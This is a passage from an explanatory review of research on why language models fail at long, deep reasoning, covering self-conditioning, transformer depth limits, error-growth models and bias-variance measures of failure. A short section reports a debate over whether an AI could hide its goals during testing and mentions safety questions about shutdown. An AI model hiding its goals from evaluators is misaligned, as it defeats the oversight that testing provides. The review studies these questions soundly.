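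But self-conditioning may have little to do with depth. Models also do worse on a single problem when the context contains a failed attempt at it, even though the attempt adds no steps to the problem. Self-conditioning seems to be one form of a wider difficulty in ignoring mistakes already in the context. Long tasks expose this difficulty because they give a model more chances to make mistakes and then read them back.

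### Is a running sum a test of reasoning?

Sinha and colleagues argue that researchers should not mistake failures of execution for an inability to reason. They think models must have had the plan for the Apple puzzles, for example, because the models made many correct moves before going wrong.

A correct beginning doesn't establish that a model has a sound plan, because the model could also be reproducing a partly memorized solution or using a method that only works for the opening. When two copies of Gemini took turns at the Tower of Hanoi, they mostly made legal moves but failed to choose useful ones.

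Sinha and colleagues also treat execution as part of reasoning, since they define a reasoning task as one that requires planning the steps and then executing them. A mathematician who keeps losing track of which cases are left to check will not finish the proof, however good the strategy. But the running-sum task does not require the model to decide what to do next. Sinha and colleagues accept this, and describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

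If a model fails even when it is given the plan, bad planning isn't needed to explain that failure. This doesn't show that poor execution is to blame when the same model fails a task without a plan. Planning and execution can also be hard to separate, because the next step often depends on the result of the last. A Tower of Hanoi player who has lost track of the discs will plan the next move from the wrong position.

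### Do agents fail in the same way?

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading another team's notes on failed agent runs. They counted cases where an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake until the task failed. They estimate these were roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research with tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based world). In one WebShop run, an agent kept rephrasing its search and paging through irrelevant results.

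These figures are rough, as the researchers acknowledge, because whether a step in such a task is correct is often a matter of judgement. An agent may also repeat a useless search because it can't think of a better one, in which case it would have done so even without the earlier attempts in its context.

Other studies of agents also find many mistakes that persist, like the one in Serval's counter. On *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, the most common type of long-horizon error was a turn that was correct in itself but used a wrong result from earlier. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original mistake typically came in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it.

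Agents sometimes recover from errors, and an earlier mistake may help them do so. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors in the same run. Agents recovered from 76% of later errors when the earlier error was of the same type, and from 47.5% when it was of a different type. The researchers suggest that agents can reuse what worked the first time. However, some types of error may be easier to recover from, and those could make up more of the same-type pairs.

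## Is there a limit on depth built into the architecture?

Self-conditioning disappeared in models that think before they answer, but no amount of training would get a model past a limit built into the network's design. Such a limit would strengthen the case that depth failures are distinct from general capability limits. Theorists have found one for a single pass through the network, but it's less clear whether a written chain of thought has a similar limit.

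### What one pass can do

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. The network keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer updates that list using attention to draw on the lists for earlier tokens. A layer updates the lists for all tokens at once, from the results of the layer below, so the longest chain of dependent operations runs from the bottom of the stack to the top. A longer input adds parallel work within each layer but doesn't add layers.

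Suppose there are five different cups in a row and a list of instructions, such as "swap the first two" or "move the last cup to the front". The cups have 120 possible arrangements, and the task is to work out the final one. Following the instructions in order takes one step per instruction. A faster method combines the first instruction with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then combines the results in pairs until a single rearrangement is left. That takes ten rounds for 1,024 instructions, and each doubling of the list adds another round. A network with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited number of rounds, so it can't handle a long enough list unless there is a shortcut.

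Some problems have a shortcut. A circuit whose gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs can add up a list of numbers in a fixed number of rounds, however long the list is. The four-cup problem also has a shortcut, but nobody has found one for five cups, and most computer scientists think none exists. The problems that these majority-vote circuits can solve in a fixed number of rounds, with a reasonable number of gates, form a class called TC⁰. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that the five-cup problem is as hard as any in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and is probably larger.

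Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, recount earlier proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. If the two classes differ, no such transformer can solve the five-cup problem for lists of every length. This holds for any weights, so no method of training can change it. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) showed a related limit on a single transformer layer, which can't reliably combine two look-ups, such as finding a person's grandparent by way of the parent, once there are enough people to look up.

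The TC⁰ result doesn't give the list length at which a particular model fails. The pairing method needs so few rounds that a model with 80 layers could in principle handle thousands of instructions, so the theory can't explain why a model fails at 20 steps.

### What a chain of thought adds

A model makes another pass through the network for each token it writes. If it writes down the arrangement of the cups after each instruction, each pass only has to apply one instruction to the latest arrangement. The number of dependent operations then grows with the length of the chain, so the limit on each pass no longer limits the whole calculation.

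How much this helps depends on how long the chain is compared with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal proved the following results for an input of *n* tokens, some of which rely on standard conjectures:

| Length of the chain | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* steps | At most, problems that need very little memory |
| About *n* steps | Any task that tracks a fixed set of possible states, including the five cups |
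| Up to a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A very short chain of thought may add nothing useful, since Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a reasoning problem for which about log *n* steps would help. Feng and colleagues had already shown that a chain lets transformers solve a particular arithmetic problem that they probably can't solve without one. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a proof by Li and colleagues that a chain lets a model with a fixed number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

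These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The constructions also use an idealised form of attention, split equally among the chosen tokens with none given to the rest. A real model makes mistakes, and has more chances to make them in a longer chain. Any limit on written reasoning has to come from how often steps go wrong, and from whether that rate rises as the chain grows.

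### The Deterministic Horizon

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo and colleagues argue that attention imposes such a limit. Their main test, PermutationProbe, resembles the cup problem. The model must rearrange a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. The depth is the smallest number of swaps needed, which ranges from 1 to 60. For example, turning 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 takes three swaps because three pairs are in the wrong order. A program applies the model's swaps to the starting row and checks the result against the target, so a solution with more swaps than necessary still counts as a success.

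The researchers tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5. There were five conditions:

1. The model wrote out its reasoning without help.
2. The prompt also gave the smallest number of swaps.
3. The model could call a solver that finds a shortest solution.
4. The prompt encouraged the model to take as many steps as it needed.
5. The model first had extra training, known as fine-tuning, on 5,000 worked solutions of the shortest length. Only Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, went through this.

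GPT-4o's accuracy fell steeply with depth unless it had the solver:

| Depth | Unaided | Told the depth | With the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 87.5% | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 64.5% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 43.0% | 51.4% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 25.8% | 30.4% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 13.9% | 16.3% | 86.7% |
| Over 50 | 6.6% | 8.0% | 82.3% |

On problems deeper than 20 swaps, the twelve models scored between 17% and 42% unaided and between 76% and 94% with the solver. Telling them the depth added 3.6 to 6.9 percentage points, encouraging them to take more steps added about one, and fine-tuning added 0.9. The depth at which unaided accuracy fell to 50%, which Guo and colleagues call the deterministic horizon, ranged from 19 for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. They found similar horizons, from 19 to 30, on seven other kinds of task, including tracing the variables in a program and navigating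 a website.

To explain the decline, they propose that the chance of a mistake at step *d* is

ε(*d*) = ε₀ + γ*d*/*L*

where ε₀ is a baseline error rate, γ is the rate at which attention deteriorates, and *L* is the number of steps over which attention stays usable. Only the ratio γ/*L* can be estimated from the data. For GPT-4o, the baseline is 2% and the ratio is 0.001, so the error rate rises from 2.1% at the first step to 5% at the thirtieth. Adding up these rates gives an upper limit on the chance of completing *m* steps without a mistake:

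exp(−*m*ε₀ − γ*m*(*m* + 1)/2*L*)

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At 30 steps the two terms are about 0.60 and 0.45, which together limit accuracy to 35%. GPT-4o's accuracy at that depth was 34%. The baseline rate alone would give a limit of 55% and a horizon of about 35 steps instead of 22. Across 5,000 problems, the model with the quadratic term fit significantly better than the constant-error baseline.

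Guo and colleagues attribute the rising error rate to attention, which spreads more thinly as the chain gets longer. The network has enough capacity overall. The researchers roughly estimate that one attention layer in a model the size of GPT-4o could distinguish about 2 to the power of 18,425 states, whereas a row of 16 items has only about 2 to the power of 44 arrangements.

### Is the chain too long, or the problem too big?

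Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, offer a different account of why long reasoning fails. In their model, a step can go wrong in two ways. The reasoner may choose the wrong sub-problem, which is more likely when the whole problem is large, or may solve the sub-problem incorrectly, which is more likely when it contains many operations. For a problem with *T* operations divided into *N* steps, accuracy is proportional to

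[(1 − *T*/*C*)(1 − *T*/*NM*)]ᴺ

where *M* is roughly the number of operations the model can handle in one step and *C* is the size of the largest problem its training has prepared it for. With too few steps, each one is too hard. With too many, there are more chances to go wrong. The best length lies in between, and the formula implies that it grows with the difficulty of the problem and shrinks as models become more capable.

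Wu and colleagues trained small models to add and found that using more steps can reduce accuracy. On sums with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time when it used 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. On hard competition mathematics, the best number of steps was 14 for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 4 for one with 72 billion.

Other researchers have found a best length for reasoning. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that accuracy on a range of logic and state-tracking tasks peaks at a certain amount of reasoning. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) explains the peak as a balance between underfitting and overfitting, and *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best length from a different theory. So a decline in accuracy with very long reasoning is not in itself evidence for an attention limit.

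Guo and colleagues distinguish their account from the simple version of Wu's formula, in which every step of a given chain is equally likely to go wrong. In their account, later steps are more likely to go wrong, and they treat the quadratic term as support for this.

But Wu's formula produces a quadratic term too. If the model does one operation per step, *N* equals *T*, and the formula is approximately exp(−*T*/*M* − *T*²/*C*). With *M* = 50 and *C* = 2,000, values chosen here to match GPT-4o's fitted curve, it gives 35% accuracy at 30 steps, just as Guo's does. The square appears because a bigger problem has more steps and each step is more likely to fail, even if the last is no more likely to fail than the first. Accuracy by depth is therefore not enough to distinguish the two accounts.

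Another complication is that PermutationProbe's deeper problems use longer rows, which are harder to copy correctly at every step. The rows have to be longer because a row of 8 items never needs more than 28 swaps. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and point to two other tasks that vary the depth while keeping the size of the state fixed. Those tasks have similar horizons, so long rows aren't needed to produce a short horizon. But the fit that favoured the quadratic term used the permutation problems.

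As with the Tower of Hanoi, the position of the first error would be better evidence. If errors depend on the size of the problem, the first error should come sooner in a fifty-swap problem than in a twenty-swap problem with the same number of items. Guo and colleagues define a measure of when the first error occurs, but estimate error rates from final accuracy at each depth.

### What if training doesn't help?

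They also propose a test based on training. Training on good solutions should help a model that fails because it has had too little practice or prefers short answers, but not one that has reached a limit of its architecture. They expected fine-tuning to add at least 5 points if the failure came from preference and less than 3 if it came from the architecture. It added 0.9 points, which matches the architectural prediction. They expected encouragement to reason at length to add more than 10 points if the failure came from preference and less than 2 if it came from the architecture, and the result was again below 2.

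This is weak evidence against Wu and colleagues' account. Guo and colleagues say that they extrapolated the thresholds themselves, since these aren't in Wu's paper. On Wu's account, encouraging a model to write more should do little if its chains are already close to the best length, and do harm if they are too long.

The two papers also use "optimal length" differently. Guo and colleagues mean the smallest number of swaps, with one swap per line, while Wu and colleagues mean the number of steps that gives a particular model its best accuracy. Wu and colleagues' adding model did much better with about five additions per step than with one, so training on one swap per line doesn't test their advice. When they trained a small model on chains of the length that suited it, it outperformed a larger model trained on chains of mixed lengths.

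The results by depth are better evidence that something resisted training:

| Depth | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 86.5% | 92.7% | 6.2 |
| 11–20 | 61.2% | 64.9% | 3.7 |
| 21–30 | 27.7% | 29.3% | 1.6 |
| 31–40 | 16.5% | 16.9% | 0.4 |
| Over 40 | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.2 |

Fine-tuning nearly halved the failure rate on shallow problems, from 13.5% to 7.3%. If it had reduced the error rate by the same proportion at every step, accuracy at depths 21 to 30 would have risen from 28% to about 50%, but it rose to only 29%. Training sets with more of the hard problems did no better.

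Still, this result comes from one small model trained on 5,000 examples. The examples were all perfect solutions, so the model didn't practice noticing and recovering from mistakes. Reinforcement learning on its own attempts might have given it that practice. Reinforcement learning did help in Yu and colleagues' experiments on combining facts, though mainly at the depths covered in training.

The horizons also seem to depend on training. o3-mini had the longest horizon, at 31, ahead of o3 at 29 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 27, although Guo and colleagues describe o3-mini as the smallest of the three. They suggest that its way of reasoning extends its horizon beyond what one would predict from its architecture. If so, the architecture alone doesn't determine the horizon.

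If training removes a failure, the architecture didn't make it unavoidable. But a failure that persists after training isn't necessarily architectural, because a different method or more data might still remove it. Showing that no training method could remove it requires a proof, like the one for TC⁰, which applies only to models that answer immediately.

### How good is the evidence about attention?

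Guo and colleagues measured attention directly in five models with public weights, using entropy, which is higher when attention is spread over more tokens. Entropy rose steadily along the chain, and accuracy was lower where entropy was higher, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.74. But entropy rises and accuracy falls as a chain gets longer, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Some of the rise in entropy is also automatic, because later tokens have more preceding text to attend to.

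The measured rise in entropy is too small to explain the errors. To produce the estimated growth in GPT-4o's error rate, the combined effect on attention would have to be about 5% per step. Rising entropy accounts for about 0.55%, or 11% of that. Guo and colleagues attribute the other 89% to a decline in attention to the tokens that record the current state, but they did not measure that decline separately. A much better test of the mechanism would be to sharpen a model's attention partway through a chain and check whether its errors fall.

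The link to architecture also relies on a pattern across models. Among four models with public weights, the horizon was roughly proportional to the square root of the network's width (the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token). Four models are too few to establish this relationship, especially since two have the same width and the same horizon. Guo and colleagues report that a formula based on the total number of parameters fits at least as well, so the pattern could just mean that larger models do better.

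Two of those four points also look odd beside GPT-4o. Llama-3.3-70B has a reported horizon of 28, against 22 for GPT-4o, but on all problems deeper than 20 it scored 24.6%, against GPT-4o's 28.3%. Qwen-2.5-72B also has a reported horizon of 28 and scored 27.8% on those problems. For both of Llama's figures to be right, its accuracy would have to stay above 50% up to about depth 28 and then fall well below GPT-4o's, which doesn't fit the smooth curve of the error model.

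Output caps and timeouts are less of a concern. The researchers capped visible output at 8,192 tokens and did not record how often the cap cut answers short. But if a line with a 16-item row takes about 50 tokens, sixty swaps need only about 3,000. Of the 2,880 failed attempts they sampled, they excluded only 12 because a cap or timeout had cut them off. The cap could still matter for a model that explores many routes before choosing one.

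They also reduced Llama-3.3-70B's context window (the amount of text it can take in) from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, and its horizon barely changed. This shows that the maximum window doesn't limit the model here. It provides little evidence about whether long contexts cause errors, because the model's answers averaged about 1,400 tokens and fit easily in either window.

The comparison with the solver is the least informative about where the model fails, because the solver returns a complete solution and so replaces both the model's choice of swaps and its tracking of the row. A tool that only applied the model's chosen swap and returned the new row would separate the two.

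### Why can a model add 2,000 numbers?

A limit of 19 to 31 steps is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's running sums of more than 2,100 words. A model with a 50% chance of failing within 22 steps makes a mistake on about one step in 32, while the running-sum result corresponds to a mistake on about one step in 9,800. The running sum is also a state-tracking task, so it falls within the stated scope of Guo and colleagues' claim.

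One difference is the size of the state, but this can't be the main reason. After 2,000 words, the total is typically in the low thousands, which takes about 13 bits to specify, whereas the order of 16 items takes 44. But in another of Guo's tasks, the model follows a simple machine that is always in one of 4, 8 or 16 states, which takes at most 4 bits. GPT-4o's horizon there was 21, slightly shorter than on the permutations. If the main limit were bandwidth for carrying the state, this task should have been much easier.

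The model has to choose each swap in the permutation puzzle, while the running sum involves no choices. The puzzle can be solved without search, because swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order brings the row one step closer to the target, but a model that doesn't use this rule may still choose swaps that don't help. In 21% of the failed attempts that the researchers classified, the model declared success too early, and in 11% it got stuck in a loop. Search can't be the whole explanation, though, because the machine task doesn't involve choices either.

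Addition is also more forgiving than swaps because a model can add the numbers in any order, work out subtotals for groups of ten, and add everything again to check. Swaps have to be done in order. In Guo's study, a chain of modular arithmetic that mixed addition with multiplication also had to be done in order, and GPT-4o's horizon on it was 24.

The remaining difference is in which models were tested and how much they reasoned. GPT-5 was not among the twelve, and GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model. Guo and colleagues ran o3 and o3-mini at medium effort and describe the two models' horizons as lower bounds. More effort gives a model room to recheck its work. The error model doesn't account for rechecking, because it treats the first mistake as final.

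The running sum limits how general the proposed error growth can be. If GPT-5's error rate rose by a fixed amount with each word, that increase would have to be at least 10,000 times smaller than the one estimated for GPT-4o on permutations. Even if GPT-5 added ten words at a time, the increase would have to be about 100 times smaller. Attention may well become less reliable along a chain, but how quickly this happens must depend heavily on the task, the model or the way the model reasons.

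Running GPT-5 on the 16-state machine would narrow this down. If it kept track for thousands of steps, the short horizons would look like a limitation of the models Guo and colleagues tested, or of the effort they allowed. If it failed after about thirty steps, the running sum would be the exception, probably because addition is easy to regroup and check.

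## Are errors on long reasoning random or systematic?

Suppose GPT-5 did lose track of the 16-state machine after a few hundred steps. Running it thirty more times on the same sequence would show whether it makes the same error each time. If it sometimes reaches the right state, it can probably do the task, but unreliably. If it gives the same wrong state in all thirty runs, it more likely has a gap or a false belief, such as consistently misreading a rule. Different models can share such an error, as some did in Rathva's study.

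Occasional success can also be luck. A model that has completely lost track of the state will still name the right one about once in 16 guesses and answer a four-option multiple-choice question correctly a quarter of the time.

### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how widely the individual answers spread around that average:

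error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model is wrong in the same way every time, and 1 if its errors average out to zero. Statisticians usually measure variance across many retrainings of a model. Here the model stays fixed, and the variation comes mainly from the random choice of each token.

In the simplest case, a test scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the model passes with probability *q*, its average score is *q*, which is 1 − *q* short of the target of 1. Bias² is therefore (1 − *q*)², variance is *q*(1 − *q*), and the two add up to 1 − *q*. Variance as a fraction of this total is *q*.

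So for a single pass-or-fail question, error-incoherence equals the success rate. It also can't show whether the failures resemble each other, because every failure scores zero. If a model fails all thirty attempts at a question, its error-incoherence is 0 whether the wrong answers are all different or all identical.

Pass-or-fail scoring can make random errors look systematic on long tasks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a random slip at each step of a running sum. Its errors are entirely random, but its pass-or-fail error-incoherence equals its chance of a run without mistakes, which falls from 90% at ten steps to 0.7% at five hundred. At five hundred steps, its errors would therefore look almost completely systematic. Comparing the totals themselves would better show that the errors are random, since thirty runs would produce many different wrong totals.

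Multiple-choice scoring keeps some of this information because it records which wrong option the model chose. One method represents each answer as four numbers (1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others) and measures its squared distance from the correct answer. The table compares the two kinds of scoring for one question.

| Answers over many attempts | Success rate | Error-incoherence, pass or fail | Error-incoherence, by option |
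|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly spread over the three wrong options | 0% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Evenly spread over all four options | 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Half correct, half one wrong option | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Scoring by option distinguishes repeating the same mistake from making scattered ones. But a model that guesses at random gets the same value, 0.50, as a model that is right half the time and otherwise always makes one particular mistake. A high value is therefore evidence of an unreliable ability only if the success rate is also above chance.

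Hägele and colleagues' main results for commercial models come from a format in which the model gives a probability for each option. A model that assigns 25% to each of four options on every attempt has no variance, so its uncertainty counts as bias.

### Averaging over many questions

For a set of questions, error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error, and it provides information that the success rate alone does not. For example, a model could have 50% accuracy on each of two sets of pass-or-fail questions. If it passes each question in the first set half the time, its error-incoherence on that set is 0.5. If it always passes half the questions in the second set and always fails the rest, its error-incoherence on that set is 0.

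With pass-or-fail scoring, error-incoherence is the chance that a new attempt passes when you pick one of the model's failed attempts at random and rerun that question. That chance is one half in the first set and zero in the second. METR's agents are closer to the second set, because their repeated runs mostly ended the same way.

### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, though not every model on every task. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and a set of safety questions on topics such as being shut down. They also used SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix reported bugs in real software and unit tests check each fix. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they put ten different selections of worked examples in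 the prompt and collected three answers with each selection.

They then sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them, divided them into equal groups, and calculated the error-incoherence of each. Groups with longer reasoning had higher error-incoherence for every model and task. On SWE-bench, where they counted actions instead of tokens, this means roughly that a failed unit test was more likely to pass on a retry if the task took the agent many actions. This may seem surprising, since a harder task should also be harder the second time.

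The size of the effect varied by model on SWE-bench, where o3-mini began with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest rise, while o4-mini began higher and rose more slowly. On GPQA, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given length, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

Some of the safety questions asked for free text, which has no single correct answer, so bias could not be measured. The researchers instead used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far apart the answers were. With few exceptions, they were further apart when the reasoning was longer. When asked a multiple-choice question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

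The last experiment is the closest to a test of reasoning depth, because every step is of the same kind and starts where the previous one ended. The researchers trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves in small steps to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each transformer then took 2,048 steps on its own, and error-incoherence rose over those steps in all of them. Larger transformers stayed on the correct path for longer, and increasing size reduced bias much faster than variance.

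However, "variance" in this experiment means variation across 4,096 different starting points, not across repeated runs. The transformers always chose the most likely token, so a second run from the same starting point would end in the same place. The result shows that the errors differed from one problem to another, which is compatible with each error being repeatable.

### Does longer reasoning scatter the answers?

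Models reason for longer on harder questions and answer them less accurately. The rise in error-incoherence may therefore be an effect of difficulty rather than length. Longer reasoning also does not always mean a deeper problem.

To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median length. Error-incoherence was much higher in the longer half, while accuracy differed little. Differences between questions can't explain this, but a bad start might, because a model that starts badly may keep revising its answer, making its output both longer and less predictable. Some questions may also allow a short argument for only one option and longer arguments for several, which would produce the same pattern in any model. The estimates for each half are also less stable, because each half has only about 15 answers per question and the researchers found that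 their measures settled at around 30.

A better test is to vary the amount of reasoning. When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length alone made answers less consistent, a larger budget should have increased error-incoherence. But the companies don't publish how these settings work, and a larger budget may also bring more checking and backtracking, which could hide a harmful effect of length.

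Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained many versions of three models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, varying the penalty for long answers. Accuracy usually peaked at a medium answer length. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best penalised version of the largest model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version with no penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000.

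As outputs got longer, the most common answer to each problem was correct on more problems, even where the accuracy of single attempts had stopped rising or begun to fall. At the longest lengths, more of the individual attempts differed from that answer. This suggests that, at least in small models, accuracy drops beyond the best reasoning length described in the previous section because the model's attempts become less consistent.

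This evidence doesn't depend on sorting questions or attempts by length, so it avoids the main weakness of the comparisons by Hägele and colleagues. But the penalties change which answers the training rewards, and may alter more than length. In three of the four cases that Nohara and colleagues present in detail, the scatter was lowest near the length with the best accuracy and higher at shorter and longer lengths. Very short reasoning gave inconsistent answers because the model had not settled on one.

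Hägele and colleagues also averaged the probabilities from several attempts by o4-mini on GPQA. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts, and bias stayed the same. For example, if variance is 0.3 and bias² is 0.1, error-incoherence is 0.75, and averaging 16 attempts lowers it to about 0.16. This would happen with any independent attempts, so the result confirms that the scatter behaves like random noise but doesn't show what causes it.

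### Size and the two kinds of failure

The effect of model size on error-incoherence was mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not become less consistent on the hardest questions. Where the pattern holds, increasing model size reduces consistent mistakes faster than inconsistent ones. This fits the idea that a large model often has the ability to answer a hard question but uses it unreliably.

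Consistent mistakes are still common, however. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) distinguish failures in which a model settles early on a wrong approach from failures in which it stays uncertain throughout. In the first kind, the model tends to repeat its wrong answer, so asking again usually won't expose the mistake. To tell the two apart, they used the model's uncertainty about each token to predict whether its answer would be wrong. They took it as a sign of early commitment when the opening of the chain of thought gave better predictions than the whole chain.

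They found both kinds among 23 combinations of model and benchmark, with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each label describes a model's failures on a whole benchmark, which may be a mixture of the two kinds. They also compared the whole chain with the best of several openings, so an early opening could come out ahead partly by chance. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a model's failures as all random or all systematic.

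### The dispute over misalignment

Hägele and colleagues were mainly interested in AI risk. People who study it worry about misalignment, in which a capable system consistently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Hägele and colleagues associate misalignment with bias, and erratic behaviour with variance. In a revised blog post, they call their results "a piece of evidence" that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system pursuing goals it was not trained on. They add that a system could still consistently pursue a badly chosen goal that it was trained on.

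An early version of the work used the term "incoherence" rather than "error incoherence". RobertM (2026) criticized this wording in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, arguing that the measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense, because a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent although it almost never failed. RobertM also argued that the results on model size were mixed at best, and that the experiments could not support conclusions about far more capable systems.

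Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, accepted that parts of the original blog post were sloppy and said the team had revised it. He replied that the measure describes what the remaining failures are like, however few there are. He agreed that the relationship with model size is complex but called the relationship with length "extremely robust". RobertM did not contest that finding and wrote that the paper could have honestly reported it.

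RobertM also thought the paper ignored the possibility that an AI could hide its goals during testing. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a system would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted, so its failures would count as bias. That is true of measured failures, but a system that behaves well in every test would have no failures to measure. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs tasks with well-defined targets and can't show much about hidden goals. The study is therefore modest evidence about misalignment, drawn from how models from 2025 fail at questions and coding tasks.

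In the discussion of RobertM's post, one of the researchers drew a distinction that matters more for reasoning depth, between errors that are consistent across separate attempts and errors that are consistent within one attempt. The study measured only consistency across attempts. Self-conditioning makes errors within an attempt depend on each other. If the first error falls in a different place each time, a model can have high error-incoherence even though most of the mistakes in each attempt follow from an earlier one.

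### Where in a chain do errors begin?

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for where each chain of thought first went wrong. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on AMC and AIME mathematics competition problems. They split each chain at its blank lines and had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each segment introduced an error that prevented a correct answer. People checked the quality of these judgements.

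More than 85% of the switches from a valid segment to an invalid one came in the first 30% of the chain. If every segment were equally likely to go wrong, only about 30% of the switches would fall there, and even fewer would if the error rate rose along the chain, as Guo and colleagues propose. In 43.5% of the failed chains, only one segment was invalid, meaning the model made one mistake and then reasoned sensibly from it to a wrong answer.

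The method exaggerates how early the errors come, because failed chains were much longer than successful ones and most of the extra length came after the mistake. If a model makes an error at segment 12 of a chain that would otherwise have ended at segment 30, the error is 40% of the way through. If the model then continues to segment 100, the same error is only 12% of the way through. The method may also have missed errors late in failed chains, since an error can't prevent a correct answer if the model could no longer reach one.

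The early segments of a competition problem also differ from the later ones because the model uses them to interpret the question and choose an approach, a stage that a running sum lacks. The results therefore suggest that long chains often fail because of a bad early decision, but they don't contradict the evidence that error rates rise on tasks that repeat the same step.

Zhu and colleagues then returned to the last valid segment before each error and had the model continue from there several times. In a little over 20% of the failed chains, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer. This is better evidence that the model could already solve the problem than a correct multiple-choice answer would be, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and a guess is rarely right.

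But one success is a low bar, since ten continuations with only a 3% chance each of being right would produce at least one correct answer about a quarter of the time. In nearly 80% of the failed chains, no continuation succeeded. The model may have lacked an idea it needed, the "valid" segments may already have led it towards a dead end, or it may have needed more attempts. A larger model might recover far more often, so these proportions may not be typical of current reasoning models.

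## Do depth failures reduce to known robustness problems?

A model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Robustness researchers usually study a different inconsistency, between a model's answers before and after someone changes the question. Whether depth failures are robustness problems depends on which changes robustness is taken to cover.

In the narrow sense, a model lacks robustness if it fails after a change that leaves the task the same. In the running-sum task, a researcher could reorder the rows of the table, replace *alarm* with *piano* throughout, or put blank lines between the words. The correct totals stay the same, so a model that succeeds before the change and fails after it lacks robustness. Adding a sixth word to a five-word list changes the task, because the answer is different and requires another addition. A model that handles every version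 of the five-word list and fails every version of the fifty-word list is therefore robust in the narrow sense, even though it has a depth failure.

In the wide sense, robustness problems also include failures on inputs unlike the training data. Long lists may well be unlike that data, so depth failures can count as robustness problems. But this classification explains little by itself, because almost any failure can be attributed to unfamiliar inputs when the training data is private.

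It is more informative to ask whether a specific, already known cause produces the decline. Researchers have no agreed standard for such a reduction, but two conditions seem reasonable:

1. The known cause does the same damage on shallow problems.
2. Removing the cause from deep problems removes the decline.

The first condition has to apply to single steps because small losses compound. Suppose a model solves 95% of five-word sums and 40% of fifty-word sums, and the fifty-word problems have much longer prompts. Under the constant-error baseline, 95% on five words predicts 60% on fifty, 20 points above the actual result. If the longer prompts cause this gap, padding the five-word problems to the same length should lower accuracy on them only to about 91%. This corresponds to a fall in step accuracy from 99.0% to 98.2%, which is enough to reduce accuracy on fifty-word sums to 40%.

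### Do long inputs explain the decline?

Deeper problems usually come with longer inputs, and longer inputs can reduce accuracy even when the reasoning required stays the same. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the information and the question in short problems. One task listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. The others were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and short programming exercises (HumanEval).

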